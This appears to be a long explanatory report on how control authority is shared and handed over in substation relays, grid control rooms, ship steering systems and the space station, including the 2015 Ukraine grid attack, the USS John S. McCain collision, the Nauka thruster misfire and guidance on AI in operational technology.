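Every command carries an origin code, which the relay compares with its setting. The relay can also record the code and the result, so engineers can later see whether a person or a program sent the command and, if the relay rejected it, why. Corna and Oliveira set a relay to "bay" and sent it commands with different codes. It executed those marked 1 and 4 and rejected those marked 2, 3, 5 and 6 as "blocked by hierarchy". It also rejected a command from an unidentified sender and one with a code that doesn't exist. They note that three older protocols, Modbus, DNP3 and IEC 60870-5-104,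 don't identify the source of a command, so equipment that uses them can't make this comparison.

Turning the switch to local also revokes a client's control authority. In one DNV test, an engineer turned the switch after a client had selected the breaker but before the client sent the operate command, and the relay had to reject the command. The *Bay control REC670 2.2 IEC Application manual* describes a unit that also aborts a command already in progress if the permitted source changes.

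The standard is less clear on whether the local setting also stops automatic commands. Rodriguez del Castillo raised this with the standard's users' group in *Clarifications on the local/remote concept 2/8*, noting that devices currently differ. The proposed clarification would treat a program's commands exactly like an operator's by default, with an optional setting to exempt them. VDE FNN took the opposite view in 2012, that the local setting should not affect equipment running in automatic mode.

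The users' group has the safer default, because a worker who turns a switch to local will probably expect the breaker to stay still. As long as devices differ, the maintenance procedure can't depend on that switch alone. OSHA's fourth step avoids this problem by requiring the operator to disable automatic equipment separately.

### A voltage controller and an operator, seconds apart

In this example, a breaker can connect a bank of capacitors to the local grid to raise its voltage. The breaker is open and the voltage is low. An automated voltage controller and a human operator, both in the control centre, decide to close the breaker. The breaker's relay accepts remote commands and uses VDE FNN's sample times. Each party has its own connection to the relay.

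If all goes well, the controller selects the breaker at 0 seconds and operates it at 1 second. The breaker has closed by the time the operator tries at 4 seconds, and the operator learns that it is already in position. Suppose instead that the controller's program freezes just after it selects the breaker.

| Time | Message to the relay | Relay's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Controller selects "close" | Accepts and reserves the breaker until 20 s |
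| 4 s | Operator selects "close" | Rejects: object already selected |
| 6 s | Operator tries to cancel the controller's selection | Rejects: locked by other client |
| 20 s | None | Ends the reservation without a message |
| 21 s | Operator selects "close" | Accepts and reserves the breaker until 41 s |
| 23 s | Controller resumes and sends "operate" | Rejects: locked by other client |
| 24 s | Operator sends "operate" | Accepts, closes the breaker and reports success |
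| 27 s | Controller selects "close" again | Rejects: position reached |

The last response depends on the relay's settings, since some relays accept a command to move to the position they are already in. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model error codes* lists the standard's other reasons for rejecting or ending a command, including poor equipment health and a lost connection.

The relay can reject the late command at 23 seconds without a fencing number, because it keeps its own record of who holds the reservation. But the frozen controller still locked the operator out for 16 seconds. A shorter timeout would reduce that delay, but it would also give human operators less time to check their screens between selecting and operating.

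Select-before-operate doesn't give the operator priority either. Suppose somebody reports smoke from the capacitors at 30 seconds, and the operator selects the breaker and opens it. The controller detects low voltage, makes a fresh selection and closes it again. The relay accepts both sequences because both are valid. Moving authority to the substation would block both the controller and the operator, because both use the remote level. The operator should switch the voltage controller to manual before opening the breaker. VDE FNN also describes a finer check, in which the relay uses the identifier that accompanies the origin code to determine which clients may command each switch. An engineer could use this check to exclude the controller while keeping the operator's access.

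### The 2015 attack in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had obtained staff credentials and gained control of operators' consoles, which they used to open breakers at dozens of substations. They also disabled some of the communication equipment, so operators could not simply close the breakers again from the control rooms.

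Select-before-operate would not have stopped commands like these, because a hijacked console can select a breaker and then operate it. The origin code will indicate an operator in the control centre, because the console marks everything it sends that way. In WinCC OA, for example, the client's own configuration sets both the origin level and the sender's identifier. Interlocks would not have helped much either, since they prevent dangerous combinations of switches, and opening a breaker to disconnect a line is an ordinary operation. A limit on how many substations one console may disconnect within a few minutes might have stopped the attack, but it could also obstruct an operator who has to shed load quickly to save the rest of the grid.

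Crews drove to the substations, put the equipment under manual control and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. IEC 61850 also requires that manual control always be available. Rodriguez del Castillo explains in *Clarifications on the local/remote concept 8/8* that this means a mechanical action that doesn't depend on the relay. Turning the key at the breaker to local then makes the relay reject commands from the network. This switch, which protects crews from control-room mistakes, can therefore also be used to take back control of a breaker from an intruder.

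Revoking control this way takes at least as long as the drive to the substation, and it requires enough people who know how to operate the equipment by hand. A maintenance crew already on a line during such an attack would have some protection, because a hijacked console can't remove a padlock or an earth connection.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means the computers, such as relays and the control-room systems above them, that monitor and control physical equipment. The main current guidance on AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with partner agencies from the US and six other countries. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override any existing legal duty.

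CISA is most definite about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Its reason is that they are unreliable and may give operators plausible but false information. For AI in general, it advises operators to limit active control without a human in the loop. It also warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before anyone notices.

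The guidance doesn't rule out AI control altogether. It notes that some industrial controllers already run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping a process in a known safe state. Where AI changes control logic, the guidance recommends using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person must intervene. It also recommends that operators set performance limits below which the system reverts to conventional automation or manual control.

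Manual control is a useful fallback only if staff can still do it. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills people need during a failure, and recommends training that keeps those skills in use. The Ukrainian recovery supports taking this warning seriously, since crews restored power by working without the control room.

For AI systems that only analyse data, CISA prefers that the plant send data out and the AI have no permanent connection back in. An AI tool that receives copies of measurements but has no route to the relay can't select a breaker, even if an attacker takes control of the tool.

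CISA also wants logs to identify AI separately from ordinary machines and human users. The origin codes in IEC 61850 don't separate AI from other automation, so a fixed rule for switching capacitors and a neural network would both appear as "automatic". The accompanying identifier could distinguish them if the engineers who configure the client give the AI its own, though a hijacked client could still use a false one.

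In May 2026, CISA (2026) and other agencies, from five countries in total, followed up with guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement. According to *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the guidance recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding gradually. *Agentic AI Safety Guidance*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, reports that the guidance also strongly recommends restricting agents' access to critical systems. Under either recommendation, opening a breaker would be a poor first task for an agent.

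### AI in grid control rooms

The AI tools that grid organisations described for control rooms in 2025 and 2026 mostly advise operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning systems that can give operators recommendations in real time, while the operators make the decisions. The paper is better evidence of what ERCOT considers useful than of what its control room uses every day.

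*Control Room of the Future*, by Choi, presents two tools that a US national laboratory developed for operators. SEA-IT helps operators interpret alarms and runs on the user's own computers, and eGridGPT is a generative model for the electric grid. Choi lists real-time guidance for operators and the automation of repetitive tasks among the roles of AI. SEA-IT advises operators, as does eGridGPT when it serves as their assistant. Neither description documents a case of AI commanding a breaker in a working grid.

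Humans don't make every decision in a substation. The conventional automation that Corna and Oliveira describe can already disconnect customers to protect the grid, isolate a fault or restore service without waiting for an operator. Engineers wrote its rules in advance and can test them against known conditions, which is a reason to give it authority that a language model doesn't yet have.

An AI system that only gives advice can still determine what happens to a breaker. If an operator accepts its recommendation and sends the command, the relay records code 3, which denotes a human operator at the remote level. An investigator who looks only at that record will not see that an AI was involved. Logging the AI system's inputs and outputs, as CISA advises, would fill this gap if the utility keeps the logs with synchronised times, so that investigators can match each recommendation to the command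 that followed. They would still have to find out whether the operator had checked the recommendation or merely approved it. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warned in 2024 that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations. An operator who approves every recommendation within a second or two may already have lost some of that understanding, even though the relay records each command as a human's.

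## Ships: the steering transfer on the USS John S. McCain

A ship's bridge, like a substation, has several consoles that can command the same equipment, and crews move control between them while under way. On 21 August 2017, sailors on the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain moved the steering to another console without realising it. The destroyer then turned into the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

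The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that the ship's steering had worked throughout, although the sailor at the wheel thought it had failed. For a time, the ship could be steered only from a different console.

### The order to split steering from thrust

The helm is the station with the steering wheel. The helmsman can also control the throttles, which set the speed of the two propeller shafts. The lee helm, just to the right of the wheel, is a second station where another sailor can take over the throttles. A third station, called after steering, is towards the stern.

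One helmsman was controlling both steering and thrust as the destroyer entered the strait. A current was pushing the ship to the left, so the helmsman had to hold the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right to stay on course. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain saw at 05:19 that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust speed at the same time, and ordered the lee helmsman to take over the throttles.

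Splitting the work was reasonable, but the captain chose a bad moment for it. More than 83,700 ships of over 300 gross tonnage passed through the strait in 2016, about 230 a day, and the NTSB found that changing the controls so close to other ships increased the risk of an accident. The captain could have put more people on watch before the ship entered the strait. The Diplomat (2017) reports that he delayed calling the extra watchkeepers so that the crew could rest, against the advice of the second-in-command and other senior supervisors.

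### From the order to the collision

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:19 | The captain orders the lee helmsman to take over the throttles |
| 05:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm |
| About 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| Next three minutes | The captain orders the ship to slow down, but only one shaft slows |
| Shortly before 05:24 | After steering takes control, and the rudder swings hard to port |
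| 05:24 | The ships collide |

After the steering transfer, the lee helmsman controlled the rudder without knowing it. According to The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain collision human error led to loss of helm*, the rudder moved to the centre, so the ship lost the slight right rudder that had been holding it on course. It began a slow turn to port, and turning the wheel at the helm had no effect.

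A mismatch between the throttles then made the ship turn faster. Throttles on this kind of ship are normally "ganged", so one movement changes both shafts. The crew had transferred control of one throttle before the other, and the two no longer worked together. The captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots and then to 5, a sensible precaution for a ship that can't steer, but the lee helmsman pulled back only the port throttle. The starboard shaft was still turning at the speed for 20 knots, and the difference in thrust pushed the bow further to port.

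Sailors in after steering took control about three minutes after the helmsman's report. None of them had noticed that their station was already set to 33 degrees left rudder, so the rudder swung hard to port as soon as they took control. The NTSB describes this input as brief but significant. According to the Navy's 2017 report, quoted by Paradies (2017), the crew corrected the throttles at about the same time, too late to avoid the tanker.

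A ship at 20 knots covers one nautical mile (1.85 km) in three minutes. The McCain covered less because it was slowing, but it was overtaking the tanker in the same traffic lane and already had little room.

The tanker's master saw the destroyer turning and at first expected it to pass ahead. When a collision looked likely, the master reduced speed to half ahead, and the tanker hit the destroyer at about 9.5 knots. The tanker's bow opened a hole 28 feet (8.5 metres) across. One sleeping compartment flooded in less than a minute, and only two of the 12 sailors in it escaped. Neither ship had called the other by radio or sounded the five short blasts that warn of a collision.

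### One-sided and two-sided transfer

In the destroyer's computer-assisted steering modes, two people had to act before steering could move from one station to another. Backup manual mode removed that requirement. According to the Navy's report, again as quoted by Paradies, when the helm was in backup manual, "the offer of control existed at all the other control stations". Someone at any of them could accept it without asking the helmsman. The Board's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision*, indicate that somebody probably did so from the lee helm while trying to take over the throttles.

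The Navy's written guidance made computer-assisted steering the normal mode. But according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB releases its analysis of the USS John S McCain collision*, crews on the McCain and similar ships commonly used backup manual mode.

A second confirmation might not have prevented the mistake, because both sailors were expecting a transfer and the helmsman could have approved the wrong one out of habit. But the request would at least have gone to the person steering, who had the best reason to object.

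The crew needed to know which station had control, and nobody on the bridge worked it out in time. Only one station could move the rudder at a time, so exclusive control worked throughout. The fencing numbers described earlier wouldn't have helped, because the lee helm had the newer grant and the system would have correctly rejected commands from the wheel.

A ship still needs some form of one-sided transfer. If the helmsman collapses or the bridge is on fire, after steering has to be able to take control without waiting for consent. Each method suits different circumstances:

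| Method | Who has to act | Suitable use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided transfer | Both stations | Routine handover | The current holder cannot respond |
| One-sided taking | The new station | Emergency | Somebody takes control by accident or without permission |
| One-sided release | The old station | Handover to a station known to be ready | Nobody at the new station is ready to steer |

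The McCain's consoles had an emergency override button, and pressing the one at the helm would have returned steering control to the helm. According to Professional Mariner, the crew did not fully understand the button and thought it sent control to the after station. So they did not use it, although it was the quickest remedy, and relied on after steering, whose rudder setting then made the turn sharper.

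An override also worked on a merchant ship, the BBC Africa, as it left the Houston Ship Channel on 25 August 2023. When the crew moved steering from the side of the bridge to the centre, the rudder swung hard to port, against the helmsman's actions. In this case the NTSB blamed a failure in the steering control system. The chief officer pressed the transfer button again several times without success, and after about a minute the master regained control with the emergency override (Insurance Journal, 2025). The ship struck a moored vessel, but nobody was hurt. A minute is a long time in a narrow channel, so there is a case for training crews to use the override before looking for the fault.

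The Navy has had other mix-ups over steering control. In a later sheet of lessons, the Naval Safety Command describes a sailor in after steering who mistook a ringing telephone for the steering alarm and took control without the bridge's permission. The ship was steaming close beside another to transfer supplies. Once the bridge noticed and sounded the real alarm, it regained control within a minute.

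On another ship, the crew had left control at the after steering station following checks the day before. When the helmsman got no response while leaving the pier, the sailor in after steering tried to take control, which that station already had, and the switches sent it back to the bridge instead. Finding and correcting the error took up to 20 minutes, while tugs held the ship in place. The same switch had opposite effects depending on which station already had control. A button that always gives control to the station where it is pressed would be safer, because it works even if the person pressing it is wrong about which station has control.

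In both of the McCain's transfers, the rudder moved suddenly because the new station's setting replaced the old one. It went to the centre in the first transfer and hard to port in the second. Designers can prevent this by making the new station's setting match the rudder's current position before the station takes control. The same precaution matters in handovers between drone consoles.

### Cause and remedies

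The NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective operational oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also cited the bridge team's loss of awareness of the situation around the ship and its failure to follow the emergency procedure for a loss of steering, which included warning nearby ships, as contributing factors, along with the use of backup manual mode.

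This ranking seems right. If backup manual mode was common on similar ships, crews must usually have coped with it, and a crew that knew the consoles could probably have located steering control in seconds. The McCain's lee helmsman was on temporary assignment from a cruiser with very different controls. According to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided*, the Board also concluded that the bridge team could still have avoided the collision 30 seconds beforehand. Still, the mode let one person's small slip cause a loss of steering in a crowded strait, and changing a setting across the fleet is easier than making every sailor proficient.

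Five of the Board's seven recommendations to the Navy concerned the control system or its use:

- keep destroyers with this bridge system in computer-assisted steering except in an emergency
- apply an industry standard on designing ship equipment for its users when modernising such systems
- write procedures for moving steering and thrust between all bridge stations
- explain in the technical manuals how to gang and separate the throttles
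- require helmsmen, lee helmsmen and their supervisor to demonstrate that they can use every function, including transfers

The other two dealt with the use of radio and with hours of rest. Only the second item on the list concerns equipment design. The rest depend on crews following instructions, but the McCain's crew was already using a mode that was not normal under the written guidance.

The Navy's best-documented change concerns fatigue. Surface ships must now use watch rotations that let sailors work and sleep at roughly the same times each day, and must protect that sleep time. The variety of consoles has been harder to deal with. According to the later lessons sheet, the fleet has more than 20 types, and an expert helmsman on one ship may not be an expert on another, even within the same class.

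### The rules for merchant ships

Merchant ships come under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). New Zealand's *Maritime Safety Regulations* use the convention's wording on remote control of the engines, which "shall be possible only from one location at a time". Each location needs an indicator showing which location is in control.

SOLAS also lets the crew transfer engine control between the bridge and the engine room only from the main machinery space or its control room, so the bridge can't take the engines back while an engineer is working on them. The system must also keep the thrust from changing significantly during the transfer. A similar rule for the rudder would have addressed both jumps on the McCain.

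These machinery rules apply to passenger and cargo ships, according to the US Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 6-84*. SOLAS generally covers ships on international voyages, but cargo ships only if they are of 500 gross tonnage or more. It does not bind warships, so the McCain did not have to meet these rules. The British guidance note *MGN 610* (2020) says that naval vessels are also exempt from the convention's separate chapter on navigation but should comply with it as closely as possible.

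Even if the propulsion rule had applied, it probably wouldn't have prevented the accident, because it covers the engines, not the rudder. It also allows several interconnected control positions at one location, and the helm and lee helm stood side by side on the bridge. An indicator would have helped only if the crew had known where to look and what it meant.

US rules also set a fixed order of priority. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the manual positions for controlling the engines must be able to override all remote and automatic ones. An engineer beside the machinery can therefore take control without the bridge's consent, much as a worker at a breaker can turn the key to local. Taking control without consent is less risky here because the engineer has to be in a particular place to do it and can see the machinery.

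### The code for autonomous ships

When some of a ship's controls are on land, the two stations in a handover may be in different countries. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code covers ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including ships that still carry a crew.

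The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. It applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS where the country of registration considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes warships. The IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships below 500 gross tonnage.

A trial period, the "experience-building phase", is meant to supply evidence for a mandatory version of the code. The working group ran out of time to develop a framework for this phase before the code was adopted. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*, the committee deferred the framework to its next session, in December 2026. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several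 delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target.

#### The master

Every ship under the code must have a human master, who remains responsible for its safe operation even when software is navigating. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but must be on board if anyone else is. A ship can have several masters during one voyage, but only one at a time.

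The person responsible for the ship may therefore be far from the person operating it. If two technicians are on board, the master must be too, but an operator on land may still be steering. The code gives the master the means to intervene. It also requires an override for the navigation system that is simple, works independently of the system it controls and takes effect immediately. Independence matters because, as on the BBC Africa, the ordinary transfer button may be part of the system that has failed.

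#### Remote centres and handover

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. If a centre approved to control one ship wants to add a second, the authorities may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval.

For handovers, the code sets out several expectations that bear directly on what went wrong in the Singapore Strait:

- No two locations can exercise control at the same time.
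- The centre and the ship both show clearly which location has control.
- The old and new locations synchronise all necessary information.
- The ship remains under control during the transfer.
- A transfer is still possible during a failure or emergency at the centre.

If "all necessary information" includes the current rudder and throttle settings, the third expectation would prevent a repeat of the 33-degree jump. Under the code, a new master must also have enough time to understand the situation before taking responsibility, and must already be familiar with the ship and the centre. The McCain's lee helmsman, who had recently come from another type of ship, would not have met that standard.

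The code doesn't specify whether both sides must agree to a handover. It can't require this in every case, because a centre that has lost power cannot agree, and the last expectation on the list covers that situation. A second centre, or people on board, must therefore be able to take control without the first centre's agreement. The code leaves designers to decide who may do this and how to prevent it from happening by accident.

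If a ship loses contact with one centre and a second takes over, leases and fencing numbers could keep the two from acting at once. The ship would still have to keep itself safe until the first centre's lease ran out.

For that interval, the code relies on fallback states, which designers must define and assess in advance. A ship enters a fallback state when it can no longer stay within its approved operating limits, and the risk assessment may require several independent fallback states. If intruders compromise a centre, for example, a separate mechanism has to cut off that centre's communications and control. The ship then stays in a fallback state until a secure centre is available or another location, possibly the ship itself, takes control.

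The code sets no maximum time for a handover and no minimum time for a new master to prepare. The same limits would be hard to justify for both a ferry-sized cargo ship near a port and a large carrier in mid-ocean. Trials could supply some of the missing evidence, and Japan has told the IMO about tests with four ships and two remote centres. The committee has asked its working group to design a reporting template for the experience-building phase. If the template recorded how long each handover took, whether one side or both had to act, and whether the rudder or thrust changed during the handover, the drafters of the mandatory code would have data to work from.

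## The space station: a docked module fires its thrusters against the rest

The International Space Station has two systems, one American and one Russian, for controlling its attitude, or which way it points. Controllers in Houston and Moscow transfer control between the two systems under a much stricter procedure than the one on the McCain's bridge. On 29 July 2021, about three hours after docking, a Russian module called Nauka unexpectedly fired its thrusters and turned the station over.

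### Gyroscopes and thrusters

The station has to hold a known attitude so that its antennas, solar arrays and radiators point the right way. Traces of air and slight differences in gravity along its length constantly turn it away from that attitude. *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by NASA flight directors, explains how four gyroscopes on the US side correct this. Each contains a 98-kilogram steel wheel that spins 6,600 times a minute. When electric motors tilt the wheels, the station turns slightly. The torque, or turning force, is usually 10 to 30 newton-metres, about as much as a person could produce by pushing on the end of the station's long central truss.

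The gyroscopes can absorb only a limited amount of disturbance. As they work against a steady push, their spin axes gradually line up, and once all four point the same way, they can no longer hold the station's orientation. NASA calls this saturation. A small release of air overboard can cause it within minutes.

The Russian side uses thrusters, small rocket engines on the Zvezda service module and on docked Progress cargo ships. They are far more powerful than the gyroscopes, but they burn propellant that must be brought from Earth, and they can damage the solar arrays and disturb experiments. The gyroscopes therefore control the station's orientation 99% of the time.

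Even when it has control, the US side relies on Russian equipment. When the gyroscopes approach saturation, a US computer sends a Russian one a request to fire thrusters while the gyroscopes return to a better position. The US side keeps control throughout. In June 2007, the Russian computers that command the thrusters failed while a space shuttle was docked. According to *ISS Contingency Attitude Control Recovery Method for Loss of Automatic Thruster Control*, the station could not have regained attitude control after the shuttle left without automatic thruster control.

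### The planned handover

The US and Russian sides each have one computer that manages the overall configuration, including which side is in control, and another that operates the gyroscopes or thrusters. In normal operation, the US side controls the station with Russian help, the Russian side controls it alone, or neither side controls it. NASA calls having neither side in control free drift, and uses it just after a docking, while the connection is being made rigid.

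A reboost, in which rocket engines raise the station's orbit, requires a handover in each direction. NASA gives this example, with times relative to the start of the burn:

| Time | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| −40 min | Houston and Moscow | Send preparatory commands |
| −30 min | Houston | Hands control to the Russian side and puts the US side in free drift |
| −25 min | Moscow | Starts the automatic reboost sequence |
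| −20 min | Russian computers | Turn the station to the attitude for the burn |
| 0 | Russian computers | Start the engines |
| +10 min | Moscow | Turns the station back |
| +20 min | Houston | Returns control to the US side |

Flight directors in the two centres authorise the commands over voice circuits, using procedures that they wrote and tested together. Before a new version of the US command software goes into service, engineers and flight controllers from several countries spend months testing it with the computers on both sides.

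If the gyroscopes can't hold the station's orientation, US software automatically passes control to the Russian thrusters. In some cases, the crew may do this by hand. The astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti described a simulation of such an emergency in a post published by the European Space Agency (ESA, 2013). Her crew had to turn the solar arrays to a safe angle and lock them before switching to thrusters, because the thrusters' force could have damaged the arrays.

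### The firing on 29 July 2021

Nauka was 13 metres long, weighed about 20 tonnes and had its own engines, thrusters and control system. It docked automatically with the Earth-facing side of Zvezda. Cosmonauts checked the connection for leaks and were preparing to open the hatch when the thrusters fired.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 am | Nauka docks |
| About 12:34 pm | Nauka's thrusters start firing |
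| 12:42 pm | The station loses attitude control |
| About 12:50 to 12:55 pm | Nauka's thrusters stop |
| 1:29 pm | Controllers regain attitude control |
| About 1:45 pm | Nauka's next pass over a Russian ground station |

Some of these times are approximate. NASA's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021) gives 12:45 as the time controllers noticed the firing. But SpaceNews reports that it began at about 12:34, and Zebulon Scoville, the flight director in Houston, gave the same time for the first warning in a New York Times interview reprinted by the NZ Herald. The earlier time is more likely. NASA counted 47 minutes without attitude control, ending at 1:29, so the station must have lost it by 12:42.

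Scoville had just taken over the shift from a colleague. At first he wondered whether the warning was false, but the video showed ice and thruster exhaust outside the station. Nauka was pulling the rear of the station down, so the front pitched up into a backward somersault. The station turned at up to 0.56 degrees per second, a rate of one full turn in just under 11 minutes, and the seven people on board felt almost nothing.

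Zvezda's thrusters then fired in the opposite direction. Accounts differ on how the firing began. A report from Space.com, quoted in Super Punch's *The International Space Station lost attitude control for close to an hour* (2021), describes an automatic response, while the New York Times article credits the crew. Odyssey (2021), which employed the attitude control officer on duty in Houston, says its staff led the reconfiguring of the station so that Zvezda's thrusters could restore its attitude. An automatic start followed by human intervention would fit the emergency procedure, but the published accounts don't establish whether that happened.

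Zvezda's thrusters were at a disadvantage because of where they were. A thruster's torque is its force multiplied by its distance from the station's centre of mass, measured at right angles to the thrust. Suppose one thruster pushes with 100 newtons at a distance of 20 metres:

100 N × 20 m = 2,000 N·m

That is more than 60 times the usual upper figure for the gyroscopes. An equally strong thruster 10 metres from the centre of mass would produce 1,000 newton-metres, so two would be needed to cancel the first. These distances and forces are illustrative, but Scoville described the same problem in posts collected in SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021), calling it a "force fight" to which the station had "brought a knife". Controllers therefore switched to thrusters with more force and a longer lever arm, on a Progress docked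 on the side facing away from Earth.

The rotation also made it harder to send commands to the station, because its antennas no longer pointed where they should. Houston lost contact twice, for four minutes and then for seven. Scoville declared a spacecraft emergency, which let controllers use additional antennas in the United States. Between the interruptions, ground controllers locked the solar arrays while the crew locked the radiators.

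### How the firing ended

Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 15 minutes by Scoville's account, or 20 by Odyssey's. Scoville did not know why, but the best available explanation is that they ran out of propellant. Smithsonian magazine's *What's Going on With Russia's Space Program?* reports that the emergency ended only when Nauka ran out of fuel. Some early reports, including Gizmodo's, credited Russian controllers with switching the thrusters off, but Scoville said that nobody could do so at the time. collectSPACE (2021) reports that Russian controllers disabled the thrusters to prevent a recurrence, which they could have done after the firing was over.

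An earlier fault may have shortened the emergency. According to Smithsonian magazine, a programming mistake during Nauka's flight to the station had wasted fuel and left enough for only one docking attempt. With more fuel, the thrusters could presumably have fired for longer.

Once the module's thrusters had stopped firing, Zvezda and the Progress could end the station's rotation. The station had made one and a half turns and was upside down, so controllers turned it another 180 degrees to restore its original orientation.

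NASA first reported that the station tilted by 45 degrees. On 3 August, it corrected the total to about 540 degrees and explained that the station had tilted 45 degrees when controllers discussed the loss of control with the crew, while Nauka was still firing. The first figure should have raised doubts at once, because the station's programme manager had told reporters that the station was drifting at about half a degree per second, and at that rate it would turn 45 degrees in 90 seconds.

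### The cause

The next day, Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed a brief software failure. Vladimir Solovyov, flight director of the Russian segment, said the failure had caused the module to carry out a command to turn on its engines and withdraw. Days later, Sergei Krikalev, who ran the agency's crewed programmes, said the control system had mistakenly treated Nauka as not yet docked, as The Moscow Times (2021) reports. The two explanations are compatible, since a module that has failed to dock may need to back away.

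In the longer version of his statement carried by SpaceNews, Solovyov also said that the docking mechanisms on both sides had closed. The module was therefore attached while its software operated as if it were undocked. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, added that "a human factor" might have played a part, according to DW's *Russia blames ISS incident on software glitch* (2021). Neither official explained where the command came from, why it took effect three hours after docking, or why the closed latches did not block it.

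NASA expected Roscosmos to set up a commission to find the root cause. On 12 August, NASA announced its own investigation team, but RFE/RL's *After Near-Disaster With New Russian Space Module, More Murk Over Mysterious Holes* notes that Russian engineers had almost complete control of the thrusters. Neither agency appears to have published a full technical account. Outside observers can be fairly confident that software was at fault, but they can't tell which error a later module would have to avoid.

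### Seventy minutes without a command path

Controllers normally send commands to a docked module through the station. Nauka had only just arrived, and Scoville wrote that this path "had not yet been established". Until it was, the module could receive commands only directly from a ground station in Russia, and it would not pass over one for about 70 minutes.

In *Space Station Incident Demands Independent Investigation* (2021), the space writer James Oberg blamed a longer decline in Russia's communications coverage. The Soviet Union had used tracking ships and relay satellites to reach its spacecraft around the world, but Russia had scrapped that network and was slow to replace it. With better coverage, Moscow might have noticed the firing on its own. Instead, Oberg wrote, nobody knew the thruster was on until NASA detected the station turning.

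Almost all of the revocation time here was spent waiting to transmit, whereas on a railway most of it is spent braking. A faster decision in Moscow would have made no difference, because an order to stop would not have reached Nauka until about 1:45 pm, some 50 minutes after the thrusters had stopped and about 15 minutes after the station was back under control.

On 30 July, Solovyov reported that Nauka had a reliable power and command connection to the station. For the three hours before the firing, the module had been able to move the whole station, but controllers could command it only when it passed over Russia.

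### Two controllers on one structure

The agreed procedure prevents the US and Russian sides from steering against each other, but it applies only to the computers that take part in it, and Nauka's computer did not take part. The station could therefore be in a valid control mode, with only one side in charge, while a third system pushed the other way.

A substation relay can enforce exclusive control of a breaker because every electronic command to the breaker passes through it. Nauka had no such device between its computer and its thrusters, and the station's structure responded to the sum of all the forces on it. Fencing numbers would not have helped, because a newer number could not have reached the module.

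The most direct protection would have been an interlock inside the module that prevented its thrusters from firing once the latches had closed. It would need no radio link, but if a sensor wrongly reported a closed latch during a failed docking, the module might be unable to back away from the station. Designers could require several sensors to agree, or give the module's software only a short lease on the thrusters after docking. A one-hour lease would have expired two hours before Nauka fired. The lease timer would have to run separately from the control software, because that software already had the wrong information about the docking.

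Controllers could not stop the module's thrusters, so they had to fire others against them. This limited the rotation, but it used propellant and put the structure under load from both directions. Krikalev called the station "a rather delicate structure" and said that specialists would have to assess the stress on the solar array drives and their frames. NASA found in a preliminary analysis that the station was working normally. Controllers were also fortunate that a Progress was docked where its thrusters could help and that Nauka had little propellant left.

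Switching the station to free drift, so that it stopped countering Nauka's thrusters, was not a good alternative. Free drift is safe for a short period after docking because little is pushing the station, but with Nauka still firing, the station would have turned faster and faster.

### Before the next docking

The best-documented changes concern Nauka itself. Besides disabling the thrusters, Russian specialists planned to separate the propellant tanks and purge the system with nitrogen, according to CosmoQuest's *Russia Plays Pinball With ISS and Scores TILT* (2021). These steps remove the module's ability to push the station, whether or not its software detects that it has docked. They could not be permanent for every thruster, because Nauka was later meant to control the station's roll, according to collectSPACE. Its thrusters would then have to come under the same agreed assignment as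 the station's other thrusters.

A modified Progress cargo ship carried the next Russian module, Prichal, to Nauka, where it docked on 26 November 2021 (collectSPACE, *Russia's 'Prichal' module docks to space station, adds new ports*, 2021). Four days earlier, the cosmonaut Pyotr Dubrov had practised taking over the approach by remote control from inside Zvezda. NASA's *Cosmonaut Pyotr Dubrov trains to manually dock the Prichal module* (2021) describes this as preparation for an unlikely failure and does not connect it with Nauka's thruster firing. The training also addressed a different problem, since manual control of an approach doesn't stop thrusters that fire hours after docking.

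Neither agency appears to have announced a general rule that, within a set time of docking, a new module must either have a working command path through the station or have its thrusters disabled. They may have changed their internal procedures without saying so.

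## Airliners: collision-avoidance commands that override the controller

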